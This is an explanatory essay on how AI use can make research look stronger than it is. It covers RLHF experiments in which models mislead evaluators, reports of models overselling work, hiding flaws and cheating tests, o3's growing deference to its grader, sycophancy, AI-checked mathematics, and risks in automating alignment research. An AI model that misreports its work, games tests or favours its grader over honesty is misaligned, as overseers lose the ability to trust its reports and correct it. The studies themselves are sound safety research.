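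The idea that people choose different tasks has more support. An Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. The researcher with the failed training run might test ten explanations in an afternoon instead of two. If she would once have dismissed the other eight as unlikely, she has run five times as many tests but learned much less than five times as much.

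Faster experiments could also correct some of the excessive optimism about new ideas. Si and colleagues needed 103 hours of a person's time to find out how good each idea was. If an AI agent could do that work in a day, researchers would have less reason to rely on their first impressions. This would help only if they could trust the agent's report. Models sometimes make their results look better than they are.

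It is hard to say whether the gap between felt and actual productivity has narrowed as models have improved, because METR knows of only one study that compared felt and measured gains for the same people on the same tasks, its own trial from early 2025. The typical respondent to METR's survey estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. Measured speed has risen too, so people who feel faster today are more likely to be right that AI is helping them, though they could still be wrong about how much.

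## Why do language models make weak work look strong?

People overrate work done with a language model partly because of how they read, but the model's training may also contribute, since it can reward an answer for looking good whether or not it is good.

Training on people's approval and training on tasks a computer can check are both forms of reinforcement learning. A person or a program scores the model's attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. The score is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want but can't measure directly.

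Suppose half of a model's wrong answers contain obvious errors and half contain subtle ones. Graders accept 20 percent of the answers with obvious errors and 80 percent of those with subtle errors, so they accept half of the wrong answers overall. Four in five of the wrong answers they accept contain subtle errors. If training shifts the model's errors to match that mix, the graders will accept 68 percent of its wrong answers. After another round they will accept 76 percent because more of the errors will be subtle, even though the graders are as careful as they were at the start.

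The model may still be getting better, because graders approve correct answers too. Much depends on whether correct answers or convincing wrong ones are easier to produce. If the grader is a test that can't be fooled, only correct answers score well. The problem should be worst on tasks that are hard to check because they have no clear test of success and human judgement of them is systematically flawed. For example, an honest report on an ambiguous experiment might admit three weaknesses, and a grader with only five minutes might prefer a report that admits none.

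### A 2024 experiment and its flaws

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's approval, makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They trained small models either to write short programs or to answer two-choice questions about a long passage and give an argument for the chosen answer.

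A second model supplied the reward for the questions. In one version this model had learned from people's general preferences between chatbot answers, and in the other from their judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward depended on passing each problem's two simplest tests, which roughly imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

Evaluators then judged work from before and after this training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved more of their work. The last column of the table covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

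| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tried slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier. But the wrong programs had become harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote. Wrong answers to the questions came with more convincing invented evidence and arguments with fewer contradictions. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

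However, the experiment has a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code cut the passages very short during training. They estimate that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The second model, which supplied the reward, never saw the passage. Under these conditions a model can hardly learn to answer correctly, so training mostly rewards answers that sound correct.

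Chandna and colleagues repeated the version based on general preferences with a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. In the original experiment, it had stayed near 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

They did not repeat the other two versions or the study with human evaluators. But they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, but the paper does not mention it.

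The human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from models trained this way, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that it can, and say it already has in products trained on users' feedback. The flawed conditions may even resemble those of some research questions, where the model can't find the answer and the grader couldn't recognise it.

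### Overselling in more capable models

Ryan Greenblatt describes similar behaviour in much more capable models in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. In his experience, models often oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. This was most common on large or difficult tasks and on work that a program couldn't easily check.

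In one case, Greenblatt asked a model to change how a program handled several jobs at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code, and in its report the model described the old code as a way to keep everything compatible. When asked whether it had actually made the change, the model said it hadn't.

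Other models also disclosed problems when Greenblatt asked directly. One built a dataset in which the questions gave away part of the answer, then displayed a tidy sample without mentioning the flaw. When Greenblatt asked if there were any issues, it identified the flaw immediately. On very hard tasks, models sometimes cheated by skipping the work and producing results that appeared to meet the goal, and their reports didn't make this clear.

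These reports also misled other models. AI reviewers described simpler work reasonably well, but on harder tasks they often overstated what a project had achieved. Occasionally they missed cheating even when Greenblatt had told them to look for that exact type. Projects that cheated accomplished less but looked better, so a good review could be a poor sign of progress. Greenblatt calls the experience "slippery", because a project seems to be going well and later turns out to have achieved much less.

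Greenblatt thinks language models make weak work look strong mainly because training rewards the wrong things on tasks that are hard to check. Greenblatt suggests the behaviour comes from a mix of habits that scored well in training, and doesn't attribute it to a deliberate plan by the models. This explanation is plausible, but Greenblatt inferred it from the models' behaviour and did not test it by changing how a model was trained.

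Greenblatt based this account mainly on personal use of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and partly on other people's impressions. Greenblatt often left the models working alone for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability, so users who closely supervise a model on ordinary programming probably see less overselling. Some people told Greenblatt that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, oversold its work less.

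Greenblatt gave a 70 percent chance that within a year these problems would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using models, and a 45 percent chance that they would almost disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for future models as the earlier tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is hardly easier than doing it.

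The forecast runs until April 2027. System cards, the reports developers publish about a model's abilities and behaviour, are the best place to look for early signs, but those for two later Anthropic models give only indirect evidence. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises both. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5 percent of sampled attempts. Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and this could affect its behaviour.

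These findings suggest that the cause Greenblatt proposed was still present in July 2026, but they don't measure how often a released model oversells its work. System cards may also give too favourable a picture. Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less well behaved than their cards suggested. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model that its card described as Anthropic's best-aligned so far, still cheated on about 20 percent of impossible tasks when told not to, much like earlier models. A fixed set of tests also gets easier for each new model, while users tend to give better models harder work.

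### Research projects that declared success

Greenblatt's examples come mostly from software and small research projects. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four machine learning projects that AI agents attempted to take from idea to finished paper, three of which failed. Agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro developed the ideas, planned the experiments and judged the results, while Claude models wrote the code and the papers.

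One of the six recurring problems was what Trehan and Chopra call overexcitement, in which the system declared success despite obvious failures. In another, the system replaced the planned experiment with an easier one. One plan combined two published methods, but training hit computing limits after only 1 percent of its steps. The coding agent then switched to a simpler standard method, which it described as more efficient and in line with the latest research. The simpler program might well run, but it could no longer test the original idea.

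The fourth project produced a paper on detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training. Trehan and Chopra had to tone down its overoptimistic claims before submitting it to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. The conference accepted 48 of 254 submissions, including this one. One of the three AI reviewers found no significant weaknesses and recommended strong acceptance. The human reviewer considered the paper sound but only just good enough to accept, partly because it made comparisons mostly with simple methods.

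Four projects by one team can't show how common this behaviour is or that training on approval caused it, and newer models may do better. Trehan and Chopra quote Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke on a related problem. Sawhney and Sellke used GPT-5 Pro on open mathematical problems and found it overconfident in existing methods. They offered a different explanation, which is that mathematicians rarely publish accounts of why an obvious approach fails. Since published research in most fields favours successes, a model might learn to write optimistically from it before any grader has scored the model's work.

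### Siding with the grader

A model might learn separate habits that happen to score well, such as listing everything it has done, or it might learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Researchers call this more general strategy reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because graders mostly reward what the developers want, so a reward-seeking model will usually behave like a well-aligned one.

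To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse.

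In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't complete its task without the tool. The researchers measured how far its behaviour depended on the grader:

grader gap = broken promises if the grader rewards completion − broken promises if the grader rewards honesty

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
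| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended far more on the grader's supposed preferences. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend, of varying strength, in 14 coding tests where the supposed preferences concerned harmless matters of style. When they set other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed much less during training, so the growing deference was mostly specific to the grader.

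In other tests, two versions of o3 discussed the grader in their written reasoning in 30 to 32 percent of cases, but their final action favoured the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed some of the cases in which the model favoured the grader.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, and a test of broken promises doesn't measure how well a model reports its research. The result may not hold for other models either. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after similar training, and did not find the effect. This small project on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it counts against assuming that all such training produces reward-seeking.

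The variety of tasks in training might explain some of the difference between models. *Physics of RL*, an essay based on a toy mathematical model, proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose training reinforces 1,000 successful attempts, spread evenly over the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced up to 500 times if there are two kinds, but only ten times if there are 100. Working out what the grader will reward can succeed on every kind, so it can be reinforced up to 1,000 times in either case. In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it is very rare at first.

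*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, December 2026) presents a more general mathematical framework describing which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

However, doing what the developers intend also works across many tasks, so variety by itself doesn't favor reward-seeking. Reward-seeking has an advantage on tasks where the grader rewards the wrong thing, because a reward-seeking model scores well on them and a well-aligned one does not. To vary training without encouraging reward-seeking, developers would need graders that make fewer mistakes.

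### Agreement that raises confidence

People may also approve of an answer because it agrees with them or flatters them. This can teach a model to do so at the expense of accuracy, a tendency called sycophancy. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were sycophantic, assertive or long-winded.

In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots across three experiments. After a brief conversation with a chatbot that agreed with them, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. Chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, even though they mainly presented facts on one side. Talking to the agreeable chatbots also led people to rate themselves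 further above average on traits such as intelligence.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), a study of personal conflicts, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic answers made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated these answers higher and trusted the model more, so developers who train models on such ratings will reward flattery.

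Neither experiment tested researchers on scientific questions, where people may have weaker loyalties and better ways to check. But a researcher can easily reveal the answer she expects. If the researcher with the failed training run asks whether corrupted data could have caused the jump in her loss, a sycophantic model may agree and list only the evidence in favour. She might then treat the answer as a second opinion, even though the model has only repeated her idea with better arguments.

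In the most extreme cases, people believe they have made a major discovery with a chatbot when they have produced nonsense. Greenblatt thinks this is related to overselling, but attributes many cases, especially with older models, to the chatbot going along with the user's mood. The two problems can reinforce each other, since a model that matches the tone of its input may also build on exaggerated claims in its own earlier reports.

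### Could better models outgrow the problem?

All these failures might simply reflect a lack of ability. A model that has lost track of its instructions may report success because it can no longer identify what is missing. Trehan and Chopra's system did lose track of earlier decisions during long projects. In the experiment by Chandna and colleagues, the model learned to answer correctly once it had the information it needed. Greenblatt also found that Opus 4.6 left tasks badly unfinished much less often than Opus 4.5, mostly because it could work with five times as much text at once.

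But ability can't explain everything. The models that admitted their mistakes when Greenblatt asked could evidently recognise them, but had left them out of their reports. The two copies of the later o3 started with the same abilities, but after they learned opposite things about the grader, one broke its promise almost ten times as often as the other. The model's deference to the grader had also grown during training meant to make it more capable. Opus 4.6 cheated more than Opus 4.5 in Greenblatt's work, although Greenblatt had also started giving it tasks that made cheating more likely.

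Better models will probably produce less weak work on tasks where graders can check the results, because training then rewards correct work. Companies also have a reason to fix failures that customers notice and complain about. On tasks that are hard to check, a more capable model might do better work or just write a more convincing report, and the grader may not be able to tell which. Much of alignment research consists of such tasks, including judging whether a system is safe.

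Researchers could partly separate the two explanations by giving models work with a known flaw and comparing how often they mention the flaw in their reports with how often they identify it when asked directly. A model that cannot find the flaw should do badly on both measures. If models get better at answering the direct question but still leave the flaw out of their reports, greater ability alone is not solving the problem.

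## Can a science produce more while its scientists understand less?

When one scientist overrates what she understands, her colleagues may notice, but they are less likely to if they all use the same tools and make the same mistake. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that AI could put whole fields in this position, so that "we produce more but understand less". They consider some uses of AI in research low-risk, such as writing code that a scientist could have written herself.

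### From one scientist's illusion to a whole field's

Messeri and Crockett read publications about what AI might do for science and sorted the hopes into four roles.

| Role | Stage of research | What scientists hope AI will do |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Designing a study | Search and summarise more papers than anyone can read, and suggest hypotheses |
| Surrogate | Collecting data | Generate data that would be costly or impractical to collect, such as answers from simulated participants |
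| Quant | Analysing data | Find patterns in data too large or complex for people |
| Arbiter | Peer review | Judge papers, and predict which findings will replicate, with less effort and bias than human reviewers |

Each role creates work for the others. Surrogates produce datasets so large that scientists need Quants to analyse them, and the extra papers then need Arbiters to review them and Oracles to summarise them.

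Scientists are likely to trust these tools because the tools seem to make up for human bias and lack of time. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people trusted AI more when tasks seemed objective or difficult, or when they had a heavy workload, all of which are common in research. People also like explanations that are simple, broad and quantitative, which AI tools tend to supply.

Trust in AI tools can produce the illusion of explanatory depth. A scientist whose AI model predicts a phenomenon with 97 percent accuracy may conclude that she understands it. But an accurate model can work quite differently from the process that produced the data, so she may still not know why the phenomenon occurs or how to change it.

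Scientists can also think they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit their tools. Messeri and Crockett call this the illusion of exploratory breadth. Simulated participants can fill in a thousand questionnaires in an afternoon, but a psychologist can't use them to observe how people behave in a crowded lift. If questionnaires become that quick to complete, research on behaviour in lifts may dwindle without anyone deciding to end it.

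The illusion of objectivity is the mistaken belief that an AI tool has no point of view, or can represent everyone's. AI tools carry assumptions from their developers and training data. An Arbiter trained on past reviews might learn the reviewers' prejudices, and an editor could find these harder to spot in a numerical score than in a bad-tempered written review.

Messeri and Crockett compare the result to monoculture, the practice of growing a single crop, which is efficient but allows one disease to ruin the harvest. A science that relies on a few methods or viewpoints is vulnerable in a similar way. Suppose ten laboratories each have a failed training run and ask the same language model to explain it. If the model blames corrupted data too often, all ten may accept that explanation and treat their agreement as confirmation. Ten engineers with different backgrounds would probably have disagreed,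 which might have led someone to recheck the logs.

### Which steps have evidence?

The steps about individuals have the most support. Experiments have found both the trust and the illusion of explanatory depth, though mostly in members of the public. For scientists, Messeri and Crockett cite evidence that papers based on machine learning often make overoptimistic claims, probably because researchers outside computer science don't know the method's limits.

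The step from individuals to a whole field rests mainly on analogy. When social scientists moved their studies online, they began to rely more on self-reports and less on measures of behaviour, because questionnaires are easier to run online. This shows that a convenient tool can change what a field studies, but AI may not have the same effect. Messeri and Crockett anticipate the illusions of breadth and objectivity, but cite no study showing that scientists have experienced either. They cite many studies in which more diverse teams solved problems better or produced more influential work. Those studies give a reason to worry about losing diversity, but they didn't test whether AI reduces it.

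### Narrower topics and wider reading

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI use narrows science's focus. They studied 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify AI-using papers from their titles and abstracts, and it found about 311,000, or 0.75 percent of the total.

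Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it began leading projects 1.37 years earlier.

To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then compared how far batches of points spread out. AI papers were spread over a range 4.63 percent smaller than other papers, and the difference appeared in all six disciplines. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22 percent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Researchers seem to concentrate on popular results, particularly in areas with plenty of data, without building much on each other's work.

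This is what Messeri and Crockett would expect, but it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. The study compared AI papers with other papers, and AI papers made up less than 1 percent of the total. They could cluster around a few subjects while the rest of science stayed as broad as before. Showing a general narrowing would require evidence that some subjects lost researchers because of AI. One of the study's results suggests the opposite, since the papers citing an AI paper covered 3.46 percent more ground than those citing a non-AI paper.

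Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data predate chatbots, so "AI" in their study usually means older methods of analysing data. They also left out mathematics, computer science and the social sciences.

In the study, teams using AI were smaller, mostly because they had fewer junior scientists, about two on average compared with nearly three in other teams. This difference may matter more for understanding than the citation figures do. If junior scientists learn a field partly by doing its routine work, a field that gives this work to AI could end up with fewer people who know it well.

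Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked at chatbots more directly in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysing 2.1 million preprints, papers that authors post online themselves, from January 2018 to June 2024. They searched the abstracts for signs of AI writing, then compared the change in authors' output after their first flagged paper with the change for similar authors who had no flagged papers. Output rose by 36.2 percent on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computing, by 52.9 percent on the biology site bioRxiv, and by 59.8 percent on SSRN, which covers mainly the social sciences.

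The increase was especially large for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, reaching 89.3 percent on bioRxiv. Many of them were probably writing in a second language, and a scientist who saves weeks of work on her English doesn't necessarily understand her experiment any less.

Other results are more worrying. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference for papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference. Complex, polished prose used to be a rough sign of a careful author, and reviewers can no longer rely on it.

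But authors who adopted language models also cited a wider range of work. They were 11.9 percent more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were slightly newer and no more famous than before. This is evidence against the fear that AI will lead everyone to cite the same well-known papers.

The two studies are compatible, since a biologist could use a neural network to analyse the same popular dataset as everyone else and then use a chatbot to find an obscure book on the subject. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) treats the net effect on scientific creativity as an open question.

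Kusumegi and colleagues can't rule out other explanations for the rise in output. For example, an author entering a productive period has more chances to post a paper that the detector flags. The two studies provide decent evidence that scientists who use AI produce more, but no evidence that these scientists understand less, because neither study measured understanding.

### Does anyone need to understand a correct result?

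Perhaps it wouldn't matter much if scientists understood less. Science has long relied on results that few people understand, and a correct result is useful even to those who don't understand it. Biologists use protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold, whether or not they can follow how it produced them. Messeri and Crockett themselves accept that people benefit from expertise they don't share.

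Mathematics is the best place to examine this objection because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Mathematicians can write definitions, statements and proofs in the programming language Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

In October 2026, Axiom Math used Lean to check the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite ones. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

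The work exposed mostly minor errors in the human proof, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but 34 problems were more serious. The worst concerned a key step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

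So experts had vouched for the parts they understood, and a faulty proof of an important step still got through. This supports the objection, since the machine check found an error that the experts had missed. But the experts were still right about the theorem, so their grasp of the subject was apparently more reliable than their published argument.

OpenAI's release the same month also shows the value of checking. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day. A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in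 Lean* (2026). The three withdrawals don't establish an error rate, because nobody could have read all the other manuscripts closely in a day.

### What people still have to understand

A kernel can itself contain mistakes. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), refers to two August 2026 reports on flaws in the kernel and notes that AI agents are very good at finding such flaws. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so a false proof would have to get past several different programs. Claude wrote one of these kernels and proved it consistent under Joachim Breitner's supervision. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a flaw in Lean unless someone told it to.

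A more lasting difficulty is that Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people meant. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but is false because it allows the numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof of this version, so people would discover the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof.

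OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think a computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

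The statement of Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Some of these define the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional groups that belong to no larger family, and Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works. If a definition had left out a real group, the list would have been incomplete and the theorem could not have been proved. But the proof might still have worked if a definition had let in too many groups.

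People also need to understand a proof to use its ideas elsewhere. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue that when nobody seriously doubts a theorem, a formal proof is valuable only for what mathematicians can do with it. They describe how the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results about packing spheres in higher dimensions while another team was already working on them. That team found it easier to discard the company's code and start again, still with help from AI, than to clean it up.

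There was more doubt about correctness when OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Because of Lean, a program that checks proofs, Avigad and colleagues have little doubt that the result is right, but they call the written proof "mostly incomprehensible". A mathematician who can't follow it will struggle to adapt its method to another equation.

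Other AI results have been easier to understand and use. Avigad and colleagues praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, and Anthropic's work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Both contributed to understanding, and mathematicians later built on them.

Someone could reply that a mathematician doesn't need to understand a method to apply it elsewhere, because she can give the next problem to the model. She could also ask the model whether a theorem still holds without one of its assumptions, and have Lean check the answer. She could then answer the what-if questions that Ylikoski uses to measure understanding, but only with the model's help.

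This will sometimes work, and probably more often as models improve. But OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it reported progress on fewer than one in ten. Someone has to find another approach to the rest or decide which are worth more effort, and a proof checker can't help with that choice.

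### What mathematicians have said in 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof, produced with Claude, consisted of four pages of text and 17 million lines of Lean code (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*).

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share, follow and gain insight from, and that the AI's Lean code is not. But whether or not the code counts as a proof, the Riemann hypothesis is true, and mathematicians can now rely on it in other work. The argument is stronger as a complaint that mathematicians have learned less from the solution than they had hoped.

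*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis also admits to once announcing a theorem on a conference slide and never writing down the proof, which left others little reason to do so. Well before AI could prove theorems, mathematicians evidently rewarded people for being first to a result, sometimes at the expense of understanding.

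Ng's *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (2026) proposes changing what mathematicians get credit for, so that their job becomes improving human understanding of mathematics. Ng opposes the use of language models on environmental and ethical grounds. András Juhász of Oxford, who is more welcoming of them, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but should not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. Both want people to keep understanding mathematics, and neither requires a human to find every proof.

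Some mathematicians already use AI in ways that keep them involved. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, gives a promising argument from one model to two or three others, asks them to find faults, and then reads the argument critically. Idrissi doesn't treat the models' agreement as conclusive, because their errors are not independent. This is Messeri and Crockett's worry about monoculture on a small scale. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, uses AI and Lean to verify and improve Taylor's own papers. An author who does this already knows the intended theorem, and so is well placed to notice if the Lean version differs from it.

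Most sciences have nothing like Lean. A biologist can't run a program that confirms her explanation of how a cell works. To find its mistakes, she and her colleagues have to understand it well enough to predict what would happen if it were wrong. If they stop understanding their results, they become worse at telling which are correct. The same is true of much alignment research.

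## How could alignment research come to reward the appearance of progress?

A leading proposal for making very capable AI safe is to have AI do a growing share of the alignment research. People would then rely on that research to decide whether the next AI system is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI involved is trying to deceive anyone. The four researchers, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, released the paper in May. It presents an argument and no new experiments, so its conclusion depends on its premises.

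### Each generation helps to align the next

Under the proposal, people first build a model that can do useful alignment research and check that it is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. People and many copies of this model then work out how to align its more capable successor. Finally, they make an overall safety assessment, in which they use all the evidence to estimate how likely the successor is to be safe to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues focus on the probability that the successor is not scheming. If the assessment is favourable enough, the company deploys the successor, and its copies join the research on the next model.

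A model may be able to do the research needed to align its successor if the successor is only slightly more capable. A chain of such steps could lead safely to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. But errors can also carry over from one model to the next, because a model that passed a faulty assessment then produces evidence about its successor.

At first, agents would write code, run experiments and search models for bad behaviour, while people would make most of the difficult judgements, such as what to test and what the results meant. Later, agents would propose whole lines of research, invent the measures of success and draft the safety assessments. People would then be roughly in the position of a funding body that reads reports from the laboratories it pays for.

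Bowkis and colleagues ask what happens if this research looks convincing but contains errors that nobody notices. The company would then feel it had made progress when it hadn't, and would act on that feeling. They set aside the possibility that a scheming model could sabotage the research. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next model, in which case people would at least know it and could stop.

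### Judging a model by stand-ins

Giving a very capable model real power is not a safe way to find out whether it would misuse that power, so researchers use proxies. They test whether the model lies in staged situations, or look inside the network for signs of deception. They also train weaker models to have a known fault and check whether a safety method removes it. Someone then has to judge what these results imply about the model they want to deploy.

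Progress in making models more capable is easier to measure than progress in alignment. Developers train a model, measure its score on a set of tests, change something and try again. The score is usually a close, though imperfect, measure of what they want.

Suppose the researcher with the failed training run has moved on to a harder question, whether her company's new model is honest. The model gives honest answers in 98 percent of 5,000 staged conversations. Anyone can check that percentage, but it is much harder to tell whether the model did so because it is honest or because the conversations looked like tests. Another 5,000 conversations of the same kind would not help.

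Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if there is a clear way to tell success from failure and experts agree on the answer, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. Other tasks are fuzzy, but people can still judge some of them reliably. For example, they can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. The problem is with hard-to-check tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A safety assessment involves at least two such tasks: interpreting the proxies and combining many uncertain results into one estimate.

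Even work that looks clear-cut involves judgement. An agent that searches a model for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation, how to interpret an odd response and what to report, but a reader may see only the final number.

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate how wrong expert judgement can be with the luminiferous aether, the medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon it. The belief had been reasonable, since every other wave they knew of needed a medium. But because they all reasoned from the same assumption, their agreement was weak evidence for it. The physicists at least had an experiment that could prove them wrong, which alignment researchers may lack.

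### Why errors in AI-made research might be harder to spot

Human alignment researchers also make mistakes that nobody catches. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that automation would make this worse.

Alignment research could come to reward the appearance of progress partly because training on approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Current models still make many visible errors. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about the errors that will remain once reviewers no longer see ones like these.

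AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make and no reviewer would think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can see the name and realise it is being tested. The model might also recognise from subtle features of the writing that another model wrote the scenario.

Copies of a model share the same network and training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. They can also produce far more research than people can, so a safety assessment has to cover more evidence, with more hidden connections between its parts, and reviewers are under pressure to hurry. An argument that a superintelligence is safe might also use ideas that people cannot follow, and they would then be unable to find any errors in it however long they looked.

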